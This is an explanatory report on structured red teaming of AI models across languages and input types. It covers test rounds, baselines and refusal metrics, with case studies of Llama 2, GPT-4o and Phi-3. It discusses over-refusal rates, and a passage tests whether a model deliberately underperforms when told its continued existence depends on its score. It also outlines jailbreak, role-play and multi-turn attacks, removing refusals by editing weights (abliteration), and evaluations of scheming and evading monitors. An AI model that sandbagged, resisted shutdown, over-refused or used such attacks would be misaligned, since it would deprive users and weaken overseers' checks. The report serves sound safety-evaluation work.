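# Structured red teaming of AI models across languages and modalities

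## What structured red teaming is and why English text is not enough

Red teaming an AI model means trying to make it behave harmfully in order to find and fix its weaknesses. A tester might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a poison, use a slur, or encourage self-harm, and then record what worked. Structured red teaming organises these attempts into rounds. Each round has a set time period, model version, goals and testers, so that a team can repeat the same attacks on a later version and see whether anything has changed.

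A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), defines red teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developers. The name comes from military war games, where a red team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. Cybersecurity specialists borrowed it for simulated break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it in turn. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and draws on interviews with 22 practitioners. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that thinking in terms of an enemy directs attention to malicious users and away from harms that ordinary people meet without attacking anything, such as a model that treats speakers of a dialect worse.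 They also stress that testers decide what counts as harm when they choose their prompts and categories. If the testers in a ten-language programme all come from one country, they will mostly look for the harms they know from home.

### How it differs from a benchmark

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed scoring rule. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes benchmarks as standardised, replicable and usually automated, which lets a developer compare scores over time and between models. Red teamers, by contrast, read each answer before deciding what to try next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes this ability to adapt to the system being tested as red teaming's main advantage.

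Red teamers also look for failures that nobody has listed. When OpenAI's testers tried GPT-4o's speech functions, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which a benchmark written beforehand would probably not have tested for. Ahmad and colleagues recommend human testers especially for capabilities so new that nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure. The testers' findings can then form the basis of a benchmark.

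A drawback of red teaming is that results depend heavily on who does the testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Benchmarks, meanwhile, can miss rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, a benchmark of 1,000 such requests, drawn at random, will miss the problem entirely about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power 1,000 is 0.905). At a rate of one in 100, it would almost never miss. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives a threshold rate above which a clean benchmark result is strong evidence of safety, stronger than a single reproduced failure is evidence of danger. For rarer harms, no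 benchmark of feasible size is enough. The same bound applies to adaptive testing. An attack method that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides little evidence about either, however high its success rate.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation has made the two practices harder to tell apart, since a program can now generate and score thousands of attacks. Adapting tests to earlier results is still valuable. In *CART* (2026), an automated system that used each test result to choose the next test found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did, for every model where the two could be compared. A structured programme needs both practices. Its testers explore, and the team keeps the attacks that work in a regression set, which it reruns on each later version of the model.

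### How developers make a chat model, and which versions a team can test

A chat model takes shape in stages, and each stage leaves behind a version with its own safety behaviour.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a neural network on enormous amounts of text, often with images and audio, for weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, some of it dangerous, but it mostly continues the text it is given instead of replying to the user. Instruction training then shows the model examples of requests with good answers until it does what users ask. A model that follows instructions but has had no training to refuse is called a helpful-only model. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, typically by rewarding answers that people or another model rate as better. Developers save copies of the model,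 called checkpoints, at different points in its training.

Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. Filters screen inputs and outputs, a system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts, and account controls block abusive users. These are all mitigations, which are measures that reduce a known risk, either inside the model, like safety training, or around it.

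Real development is less orderly than this. Developers go back and forth between training and testing, and they often teach helpfulness and refusal together, so a helpful-only model may not exist unless somebody makes one on purpose. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access for red teamers, each with its own drawbacks:

| Version under test | What a round on it can show | What it misses |
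|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without mitigations | Underlying capabilities and risks, in time to shape the training | How safe the released product will be |
| Snapshot with partial mitigations | Whether the model's own refusals work | Most of the protection around the model |
| Pre-release version with model and system mitigations | Whether refusals and filters hold together | Some detection and enforcement that starts only at launch |
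| Released product | What users actually meet | Any chance to find the problem before users do |

A failure means different things depending on which version the team tests. If the product gives a harmful answer to a request in Thai, the model may have failed to refuse, the filter may work poorly in Thai, or both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, advises testing the model and the product separately because the two faults need different fixes. For the same reason, every comparison needs a baseline, an earlier measurement labelled with its model version, language and input type. A violation rate from an English text test of a helpful-only model is a poor baseline for a test of the finished product with Thai speech.

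### Violation rate and false refusal rate

The violation rate is the share of test prompts or conversations that end in an answer breaking the stated policy. Papers often call it the attack success rate. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Suppose a team sends 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests to three versions of a model:

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Violation rate | Harmless requests refused | False refusal rate |
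|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 200 | 8% | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| B | 6 of 200 | 3% | 70 of 200 | 35% |
| C | 0 of 200 | 0% | 200 of 200 | 100% |

C has the lowest violation rate of the three, but it is useless because it refuses everything. B is more likely to mislead readers of a report, because its 3% violation rate looks like a real improvement on A. B refuses ten more harmful requests than A, but also 64 more harmless ones.

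The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests is not very informative unless those requests are easy to mistake for harmful ones, because models don't refuse plainly harmless requests. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) proposed measuring this false refusal rate for cybersecurity requests, using legitimate prompts that look malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, but codellama-70B refused 70%.

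*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) measured how often 72 models broke the rules and how often they refused harmless instructions, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.10). Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, versions that broke the rules less often tended to refuse more harmless instructions (correlations of −0.89 and −0.82). Each family had only seven models, but the pattern within a family is the relevant one for a red-teaming programme, which compares successive versions of one model.

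The same trade-off appears when a model runs with its product's system prompt. Anthropic reports both rates in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, over 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmful help on 5.33% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt of the claude.ai website, it gave harmful help on 0.47% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Harmful help fell by much more than refusals rose, a comparison that requires both rates.

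Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for yes-or-no decisions, gives a way to pull two things apart: how well a model tells harmful from harmless requests, and how cautious it is overall. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of harmless requests refused, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

separation = z(H) − z(F)

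threshold = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

and a lower threshold means a more cautious model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, used these measures on open models that accept images. They sent requests that never mention an image, once as plain text and once with an empty white picture attached. In one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 90.1% to 96.8%, and a team that sent only harmful requests would have recorded an improvement. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. Put into the formulas, the threshold drops from about −0.5 to −1.2, while the separation shrinks from 1.5 to 1.2. The model had become much more cautious and somewhat worse at telling the requests apart. Of the 22 model settings in the study, the blank picture made ten stricter and seven looser. In one of the looser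 ones, refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. A test with text alone would have missed all of this.

### Why safety may not carry over from English text

The simplest reason English is not enough is that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training rarely takes place in other languages, and then only in a handful with plenty of data. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a report. Twenty offered wide multilingual support, but only five had reports that mentioned safety training and red teaming in several languages. For the rest, safety in a language such as Swahili depends largely on how much of the English safety training carries over.

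Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked inside three small open models to see what carries over between languages. They recorded the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, and used the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction" along which any new prompt can be scored. Then they scored prompts in six low-resource languages, such as Amharic and Khmer, which have little digital text available for training and testing models. Harmful prompts still scored above harmless ones most of the time, but their scores were lower than in the high-resource languages. Fewer of them reached the range associated with refusal, and the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, many refusals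 came back. So these models do retain some ability to recognize harm in low-resource languages, but the signal is often too weak to make them refuse.

Models can also be less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that 22 of 61 configurations of commercial models failed most often in English. And some harms have no English original, so translating an English test set will never produce prompts that test for them. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have taken on Western values.

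Images cause problems earlier, when the model converts them into internal codes that it processes alongside the codes for words. The two kinds of code do not line up well. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) traces this gap to pretraining and finds that models with a larger gap tend to answer harmful prompts less safely. *MMAligner* (2026) tested four models that refused far less often when a request included an image, and found that between 83% and 98% of their answers engaged with the harmful request. The main cause is therefore not a failure to understand what the image asks for, but a model can understand a request without recognizing that it is harmful.

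*Safety for Whom?* (2026) separates these possibilities for spoken requests by checking whether a model identified both the intended action and the resulting harm, and then whether it refused. A model that understands a harmful request and answers anyway needs safety training in speech, while one that neither understands nor refuses needs better comprehension before refusal training can do much good. Some models also refused requests they had not understood, and there is little reason to trust such refusals when the wording changes.

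### The grid

A test plan should therefore have three dimensions: harm area, language, and input type. Input type, also called modality, is the form in which a request arrives. A cell is one combination of the three, such as "self-harm, Hindi, speech".

The grid of harm areas, languages and input types grows quickly. AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses 12 harm areas, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover at least ten languages. With ten languages and four input types (text, image, speech and video), that makes 12 × 10 × 4 = 480 cells. English text accounts for 12 of them, or 2.5%. If every cell gets 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, a single checkpoint produces 48,000 answers, and a person who needs two minutes for each would spend 1,600 hours scoring them. Programmes therefore rely on a model judge, a language model that scores another model's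 answers, although its scores are doubtful in languages it handles badly.

Averaging the grid's cells into one score can hide a language in which the model is much less safe. Yong and colleagues recalculated published results for Vicuna, an older model whose harmlessness score averaged 69 out of 100 across languages but was only 18 in Bengali. The grid also doesn't cover everything, since real users mix languages in one sentence and an attacker can split a request between a picture and text. Teams can use the grid to decide where to test, but no team will test every cell equally thoroughly.

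### The order of the work

A programme begins with a plan that sets which cells matter most, which version of the model the testers get and what counts as a violation. The team then measures a baseline, before safety training or early in it, to compare later results against. It scores the answers with a model judge, which people check in each language, and ranks the failures by how much harm they could do and how easily they occur. Developers fix the highest-ranked failures through more safety training or through filters around the model. To retest, the team reruns the regression set, tries new attacks on the repaired cells and their neighbours, and measures false refusals again, in case the fix only made the model refuse more often.

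## Organising the programme in rounds

Testers get better with practice, the model changes every few weeks, and developers add new filters as the launch approaches. If all of these change between two rounds, nobody can tell which one caused a difference in the results. Before each round, the team therefore decides and records the question, the model version, the testers, the interface, the instructions, the record format and the stopping rule.

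### What to decide before a round starts

An invented plan for one small round could look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model give out self-harm methods more often in spoken Hindi than in written English? |
| Model version | Snapshot of 3 March, with refusal training but without filters |
| Testers | Six people fluent in Hindi and English, two of them with clinical experience |
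| Interface | Internal tool that records speech and shows a transcript |
| Instructions | The self-harm policy, a list of existing safeguards, half the time free for exploration |
| Record | Audio, transcript, English translation, severity from 1 to 5 and the reason for the score |
| Stopping rule | 40 hours of testing in each of the two conditions |

Ahmad and colleagues use "campaign" to mean a round with a fixed scope, and divide OpenAI's campaigns into four steps. The company picks testers to suit its goals, then decides which versions of the model they get. Next, it gives them an interface, instructions and a format for their notes. Finally, it sorts the results and builds repeatable tests from them.

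The goals come first because they determine who should test. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and bias, which called for testers with other experience. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen earlier test results and know which new capabilities to expect. Outside testers then add to these priorities. The drawback for a multilingual programme is that a staff with no Amharic speakers will have few early results in Amharic, and so little reason to make it a priority.

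The choice of interface also affects what testers find. With API access, they can write programs that send thousands of prompts. The consumer product is closest to what users will see, while a purpose-built feedback tool can show several answers side by side, with fixed questions about each. An open chat window encourages exploration, while a labelling tool steers testers into set tasks but produces tidier data. Instructions can also be open or structured. OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for new risks, and gives them set topics and imagined attackers when it wants to examine known ones.

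OpenAI asks testers to record the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a risk level and notes on how they arrived at it. The notes later help the team decide whether an answer broke an existing policy. If no policy covers it, the team must write one or change what it wants the model to do. Good records also let the team reuse an attack. After the DALL-E 3 campaign, OpenAI took testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used the larger set to check whether the system refused or rewrote bad requests before they reached the image generator. For speech, the record should include the original audio, because a transcript loses the accent, the tone and the noise in the room.

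Testers read and write disturbing material for hours, so Ahmad and colleagues advise fair pay, informed consent and access to mental health support. They also warn that the test records are dangerous, because a working attack in them could help others misuse the model.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) by OWASP, a non-profit known for its software security guides, divides a single exercise into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation. A team would therefore repeat these phases in each round.

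Ahmad and colleagues give no rule for when to stop. The easiest rule is a fixed number of hours, which suits a budget but leaves open how much the testers have missed. A team can get a rough idea of that from how often testers still find something new. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at

n₁ / N

where N is the number of failures recorded so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. Suppose the testers have recorded 120 failures of 30 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have turned up once. The chance that the next failure is a new kind is about 12/120, or 10%. If they record another 120 failures and only five kinds have then turned up once, it has dropped to 5/240, or about 2%, and the team might reasonably stop. The estimate holds only while the same sort of people test in the same way.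 A new tester with a different first language could find several new kinds of failure on the first morning.

### Llama 2 and the number of failures per hour

Meta tested its Llama 2 chat models in repeated rounds over several months in 2023. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contract workers and staff from outside firms, with expertise ranging from election fraud to creative writing. Each tester joined a small team devoted to one type of risk or attack, and rated the risk in every conversation on a five-point scale. Meta used the data for further safety training and then had testers attack the new version.

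The company tracked progress with two numbers. The first was the average number of prompts per tester per hour that got a violating answer. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The second was the share of earlier successful attacks, rerun as a regression set, that a new version rejected. This averaged 90% from one version to the next. Unlike the rejection rate, the hourly count also reflects new attacks.

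The hourly count is useful for planning because it shows how much work it takes to find a failure. But it depends on the testers as well as the model. It can fall because they run out of ideas or rise because they learn from each other, so a fair comparison needs testers of similar skill in both rounds. The count is also unreliable in short sessions. At 0.45 failures an hour, a tester working alone for two hours will find 0.9 failures on average. If failures turn up at random, the chance of finding none is 41% (e^−0.9), and it takes nearly seven hours to bring that down to 5%. A programme that gives each of its smaller languages one tester for one afternoon will therefore get many clean results that are only weak evidence of safety.

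Meta's testers wrote some prompts in other languages, already a known way around safeguards, but they targeted only English answers. The fall from 1.8 to 0.45 is therefore not evidence about a user who asks in Spanish and gets an answer in Spanish.

### GPT-4o in four phases

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepts text, speech, images and video, and produces text, speech and images. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June of that year. They spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries.

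| Phase | Testers | Version | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single-turn | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safety mitigations | Audio, image, text | Audio, text | Single-turn and multi-turn | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved mitigations | Audio, image, text | Audio, image, text | Multi-turn | Internal tool |
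| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multi-turn, in real time | iPhone app |

The testers in the four phases add up to 170, so some people probably took part more than once. OpenAI doesn't say which phase each finding came from, but each phase's set-up limited what testers could have found.

In the first phase, ten people tested the model with one request and one reply per conversation. A single exchange can reveal that a model answers aloud what it would refuse in writing, or that it guesses a speaker's religion from their voice. But the testers couldn't see whether the model would keep refusing after a second or third attempt. OpenAI lists no mitigations for this phase, and the results came early enough to influence the training.

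The second phase added early mitigations, which testers could now try to bypass. Longer conversations let them push after a refusal, or begin with something harmless and lead up to the real request. They could also combine an image with speech, for example by showing a photograph and asking aloud who the person was. In the third phase, the number of testers more than doubled. The model could also produce images, which made new kinds of harmful output possible. OpenAI used this phase to guide further work on the mitigations.

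In the last phase, testers used the voice mode of the iPhone app to talk to the model in real time, and could also show it video. They still reviewed and labelled the conversations in the internal tool. People talking into a phone interrupt and hesitate, and may be somewhere noisy. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor sound and interruptions while the model was speaking made its safety behaviour less reliable. Testers who type or play clean recordings to the model would be unlikely to notice this.

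Between the third and fourth phases, OpenAI changed the model version, the input types and the interface together. That is reasonable when the aim is to find new problems, but any difference in results between the two phases would be hard to explain. The company measured progress separately, with tests that it built partly from the testers' data and ran on both an early version and the released one. When users asked the model to identify someone by voice, the early version correctly refused 83% of the time and the released one 98%. The share of correct answers to acceptable requests of this type, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, also rose from 70% to 83%, so the model had become better at telling the two types of request apart.

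The 45 languages are those the testers spoke, and OpenAI doesn't say which of them they used in testing, or how much. Even if every place in the four phases had gone to a tester working in one language, with the languages shared out evenly, each language would have had fewer than four testers over four months. The ten people in the first phase would have had to test in four or five languages each to cover all 45. Findings are easiest to act on in early rounds, when the fewest languages are likely to have a tester. Some findings did depend on testers knowing languages other than English, such as the finding that the model sometimes spoke those languages with a foreign accent.

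### The Phi-3 cycle

Microsoft organised the work on its Phi-3 models, the smallest of which can run on a phone, as a loop. Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call it a "break-fix" cycle and describe five stages:

1. The developers collect safety training data from public sources and add examples aimed at failures from the previous round.
2. They train the model on this data, mixed with ordinary examples of good answers.
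3. They measure the safety and general quality of several candidates and choose which to pass on.
4. Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks those candidates.
5. The benchmark results and the red team's findings go into a list of weaknesses, which determines what data to collect next.

The developers alternated between training and measurement, trying different mixtures of data, before handing anything to the red team. This kept the team from spending time on failures that an automatic test could have caught.

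The red team worked independently of the people who did the safety training. It took its harm categories from a company-wide standard, which didn't necessarily match the categories in the training data. That difference is valuable because testers who use the developers' own list tend to miss whatever the developers forgot.

The team based its attacks on two kinds of user. A low-skilled adversary is an ordinary chatbot user who asks directly for harmful content. An intermediate adversary tries to get past the safeguards with well-known tricks, such as simple encodings and published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The team tried both in single requests and in longer conversations. In the conversations, GPT-4 played the low-skilled adversary, while people played the intermediate one, starting with harmless questions and gradually working up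 to a harmful one. The team used PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for generating attacks and scoring answers, for much of the remaining testing and checked the scores by hand. They also ran the same tests on three competing models to see whether Phi-3 was any worse. They did not plan for an expert adversary, so the results give little idea of how the models would perform against one.

Haider and colleagues measured the effect of the whole cycle by comparing the models before and after several rounds on prompts the red team had used. Harmful answers fell by 75% on average across several harm categories. This is a relative figure that does not show how many harmful answers remain, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 4% to 1% are both 75%. Haider and colleagues point out that the underlying rates are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. The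 red team's findings had also guided the safety training, so the 75% is better evidence about known weaknesses than about attacks nobody had tried.

Part of the fall may also have come from the models becoming more cautious overall. On XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, the finished Phi-3 models refused between 12.4% and 26.4% of the harmless ones, while a Llama 3 model of similar size refused 2.4%. That Llama model also refused more of the harmful prompts than two of the three Phi-3 models. Haider and colleagues give these rates only for the finished models, so the cycle's contribution to the false refusals is unknown.

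### Testing Phi-3.5 by hand in four languages

Microsoft tested the original Phi-3 models only in English. Phi-3.5, released in August 2024, had better support for other languages. The red team ran another operation on one version, Phi-3.5-MoE, in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with English as the baseline. There was little earlier work to build on, so the team recruited fluent speakers to test by hand.

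The speakers used three methods. First, they translated one set of prompts on violence, sexual content, hate speech and other topics into every language and compared the answers. They then added well-known jailbreaks to requests that the model normally refused. Finally, they drew the model into role-play over several turns, in either a general or a culture-specific setting.

The model behaved much the same in all four languages. It usually refused direct requests and resisted the common jailbreaks, though it often refused in English when the request was in another language. Role-play worked in every language, including English, and produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech. The culturally specific scenarios in Dutch and Chinese also succeeded, but the model generated similar content in English. The most serious weakness the speakers found in this model was therefore not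 specific to a language, which the team could tell only because it had tested English by the same methods.

Refusals were slightly more common in English, but the team saw no significant difference in harmful content. In Microsoft's automatic tests, refusal rates also differed between languages more than harm rates did. On XSafety, a set of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, Phi-3.5-MoE refused 87.8% in Spanish and 65.9% in Chinese. In a separate test that pushed the model to continue harmful content, it gave answers of at least moderate severity in 0.8% of Spanish cases and 0.7% of Chinese ones. The two tests use different prompts, so the second doesn't prove that the Chinese answers in the first were safe, but it suggests that a team should read some of those answers before it devotes a round of training to Chinese.

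None of the four languages is low-resource, and the red team did not test low-resource languages extensively. Haider and colleagues also do not report how many testers or prompts the manual operation used, so "no significant difference" could mean that the languages were equally safe or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

### Internal, external and embedded testers

Testers' independence depends on who pays them, who chooses the questions, how much of the model and the company they can see, and who can stop them from publishing. Few arrangements do well on all four.

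Internal testers such as Microsoft's AI Red Team can start early and see confidential material. Ahmad and colleagues consider them most useful for a model's first tests and when legal or commercial secrecy rules out external testers. They can be independent of the people who trained the model, as Microsoft's were, but they still work for the company that wants to release it.

External testers bring knowledge that the company lacks, and have less reason to overlook the product's flaws. But the developer usually decides what they see and when. The non-profit evaluator METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the version with text output. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the fact that, until recently, outsiders often got only the final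 checkpoint shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months, and a test of the model alone can't show whether the company would notice if something went wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), however, OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, includes two groups from outside the company. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, 18 university labs on six continents receive gifts with no conditions on what they study, while a separate network of specialists, including language and regional experts, joins the company's own red teaming. The labs have more freedom, but the gifts are small. NYU (2026) reported a gift of $25,000 to its Alignment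 Research Group, and Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reported the same amount for a lab at the University of Washington. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000. The specialists may do more for a multilingual programme because they test Microsoft's systems directly, although they work as part of Microsoft's operation.

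Embedded testers work inside the company but are employed by another organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (2026). It can demand cuts in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, which is important because readers can't see what was removed.

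Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on its client for money has a reason to be lenient, however much access it gets.

OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for the scope of each assessment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company with limited access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. OpenAI's chief executive,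 Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of this. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not check.

These pilots address different questions from a multilingual red team. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their own oversight, and Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither assignment would reveal that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa. To find such failures, a programme needs to give Hausa speakers access to an early version of the model, but it does not need to make them resident inspectors.

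### How much developers disclose about their rounds

The GPT-4o system card shows who tested which version, with which inputs and through which interface. It leaves out the languages testers used, the hours they worked and the number of failures in each phase, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a rate like Meta's failures per tester per hour.

Some public accounts of testing on later models give less detail about the rounds. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists the subjects of outside assessments, such as long-running autonomous work, deception and offensive cybersecurity. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says in one line that its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints, but it doesn't say how many checkpoints there were or what changed between them. The violation rates in Anthropic's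 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 can't show how many rounds came before them or what the testers found. Someone judging such a programme should ask the developer for a table like the one for GPT-4o, with added columns for tester-hours, languages used and failures found.

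## Measuring the model before safety training

Suppose a finished model gives harmful answers to 5% of the harmful requests in a test. Safety training may have lowered that rate from 60%, or the model may always have lacked the information to answer most of the requests. The team can tell which is true only if it also tested the model before safety training.

An early measurement has two other uses. It shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and therefore how strong the safeguards need to be. It also shows where harmful answers are easiest to get, so testers and developers know where to start. These two uses call for different versions of the model. A helpful-only model answers almost every harmful request, so testers can judge how dangerous its answers are. To find weak refusals, they need a version that has already learned to refuse some requests.

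### Six kinds of baseline

Reports use the word "baseline" for at least six different things:

| Baseline | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | What did the model absorb before it learned to follow instructions? | It often doesn't answer the request at all |
| Helpful-only model | What can the model do when it doesn't refuse, and how much did refusal training change? | Somebody usually has to make it specially |
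| Early checkpoint with some mitigations | Which refusals are still weak, and how far has the model come since? | It leaves out the effect of any earlier safety training |
| Previous release | Is the new model safer than the one people already use? | The model's abilities have changed along with its safeguards |
| Competitor's model | Is the model safer than others on the market? | It has safeguards that the team can't see or remove |
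| Same model on English text | Is the model as safe in another language or input type? | It can't show what safety training changed |

A pretrained model is a poor baseline for a chat test. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that pretrained models often can't hold a coherent conversation, which makes their answers hard to compare with a chat model's. Some pretrained models also already include safety work. OpenAI, for example, filtered hateful, violent and weapons-related material out of GPT-4o's pretraining data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested safety measures built into pretraining and found that models given them earlier refused harmless requests less often.

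A new model can look worse when compared with its predecessor but better when compared with a competitor. One test in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers the model behind the Meta AI assistant, used 501 requests for malicious computer commands, in English and seven translations. In English, Muse Spark 1.1 complied with 1.96% of requests, more than its predecessor (0.40%) but less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (3.40%). In Arabic it complied with 0.80%, more than both its predecessor (0.00%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.40%). Each difference amounts to a handful of requests and doesn't mean much alone, but the new model's rate was higher than its predecessor's in all eight versions of the test. Meta concluded that robustness was similar to before because the rates were still low.

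A team that uses the previous release as its baseline should rerun the old model instead of copying its published score. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) lists a violation rate of 44.6% for the first Muse Spark on a jailbreak test called StrongREJECT v2. The July report lists 25.2% for the same model on a test of the same name, and 0.5% for its successor. Using the April figure as the baseline would make the drop in violation rate look like 44 percentage points instead of 25.

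### Making a model that doesn't refuse

A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving out refusal training or by training the refusals away afterwards, as OpenAI did with its open model gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), extra training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals of these requests fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

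Outside researchers rarely get a developer's helpful-only model, but when a model's weights are public, they can edit them to remove its refusals. In this technique, called abliteration, researchers find a direction for refusal in the model's internal activity, much as Aziz and colleagues found one for harmfulness. They then change the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity along that direction. Yoon and colleagues prefer abliteration to further training because new training data could change how helpful the answers are. They concede that the edit may slightly affect other abilities, but on a multilingual test of ordinary tasks, it changed scores in other languages by nearly the same amount as in English.

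Helpful-only versions matter most in tests for dangerous knowledge, because testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. To test whether GPT-4o could help someone create a biological threat, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse.

A helpful-only model doesn't always score highest on capability tests. Meta describes its helpful-only variant as an upper bound for these tests, but that variant solved five of 11 challenges on a test of whether a model understands its own situation, while the version with refusal training solved seven. The helpful-only variant did better on three of four tests of evading monitors. A cautious team tests both versions and plans for the higher score.

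Capability scores will also be too low if the model underperforms on purpose. When Meta told the helpful-only variant to do badly on chemical and biological tests, its scores dropped by about 32 percentage points, so it was able to underperform. Meta then told the model that it was being evaluated and that its performance would decide whether it continued to exist. As this pressure increased, the model reasoned more about the evaluation, but its average score never dropped by more than 2.6 points. The model therefore probably wasn't underperforming on purpose in ordinary testing, though it may not have written down all of its reasoning.

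### Four levels of tester access

Outside testers can measure only what the developer gives them. Ahmad and colleagues weigh the four levels of access introduced earlier as follows:

| Access | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot without mitigations | Results can shape the first training after pretraining, and refusals don't get in the way of the search for new risks | Hard to use, may understate the model's abilities, and often takes extra engineering to provide |
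| Snapshot with partial mitigations | Includes abilities gained from later training, and results can shape the first filters | Behaves differently from the finished product |
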